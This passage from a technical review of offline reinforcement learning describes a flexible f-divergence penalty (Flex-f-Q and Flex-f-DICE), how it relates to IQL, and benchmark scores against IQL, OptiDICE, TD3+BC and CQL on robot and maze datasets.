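| Robots, medium-replay | 80.6 | 83.1 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
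| Robots, medium-expert | 107.5 | 107.6 | 106.6 | 105.7 |
| Ant mazes | 72.0 | 70.0 | 75.3 | 71.7 |

A squared-error penalty with a well-chosen strength scores about as well as one that can move between support and KL constraints, although the scores come from separate papers with different numbers of seeds.

### A divergence with an adjustable shape

Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, change the shape of the penalty instead. An f-divergence averages a convex function f(x) over the data, and the density ratio x here compares how often the learned policy and the dataset visit each state-action pair. Their version joins two functions at a threshold t:

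f(x) = c₋ f₋(x) for x < t, and c₊ f₊(x) for x ≥ t

A linear correction joins the two pieces smoothly. The penalty for making a pair rarer than in the data can then differ from the penalty for making it more common.

The algorithm computes the scales c₊ and c₋ from each batch of data. It first takes the cosine similarity between the clone's densities for the logged actions and the exponentials of those actions' advantages. It sets δ to this similarity or 0.3, whichever is larger, then sets c₊ to 1/δ and c₋ to 1/(1 − δ). If the common actions are also the good ones, δ is high and the policy can favour them with little penalty. The threshold follows the average advantage.

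IQL is a special case, with chi-squared functions on both sides, t = 1, c₊ = 1/τ and c₋ = 1/(1 − τ). Here, the rule amounts to choosing IQL's expectile τ from the data. The rule applies one pair of scales to all states in a batch, so it does not address the state-by-state conflict in the ReDS maze.

Wang and colleagues built datasets from two, four or ten deterministic policies of different skill. They used the flexible divergence in an algorithm much like IQL, which gave Flex-f-Q, and in OptiDICE, which gave Flex-f-DICE. OptiDICE estimates the density ratio and uses it to weight imitation. The table shows scores averaged over five seeds per dataset.

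| Tasks | Datasets | IQL | Flex-f-Q | OptiDICE | Flex-f-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 12 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 78.0 | 88.2 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| Robot hand (D4RL data) | 4 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 20.6 |

Flex-f-DICE beats OptiDICE on 17 of the 22 datasets. On the simulated robots, both methods join the same two functions, so the 10-point gain is fairly direct evidence that adapting the scales and threshold helps. Flex-f-Q's smaller gain over IQL is harder to interpret because Flex-f-Q also uses larger batches and scales the rewards differently.

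TD3+BC and CQL were further behind, averaging only 35.4 and 24.5 on the same robot datasets. The datasets that mix two policies are composed like D4RL's medium-expert data, but without the noise. On the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah versions, IQL averaged 77, TD3+BC 20 and CQL 14. Data without noise contain almost no information about neighbouring actions, which hurts any method whose critic learns from the policy's own actions. This is a likelier common cause of the two low scores than squared error's pull towards the mean of two modes, which could explain TD3+BC's result but is absent from CQL. TD3+BC also ran with its default weight, so tuning might have closed part of the gap.
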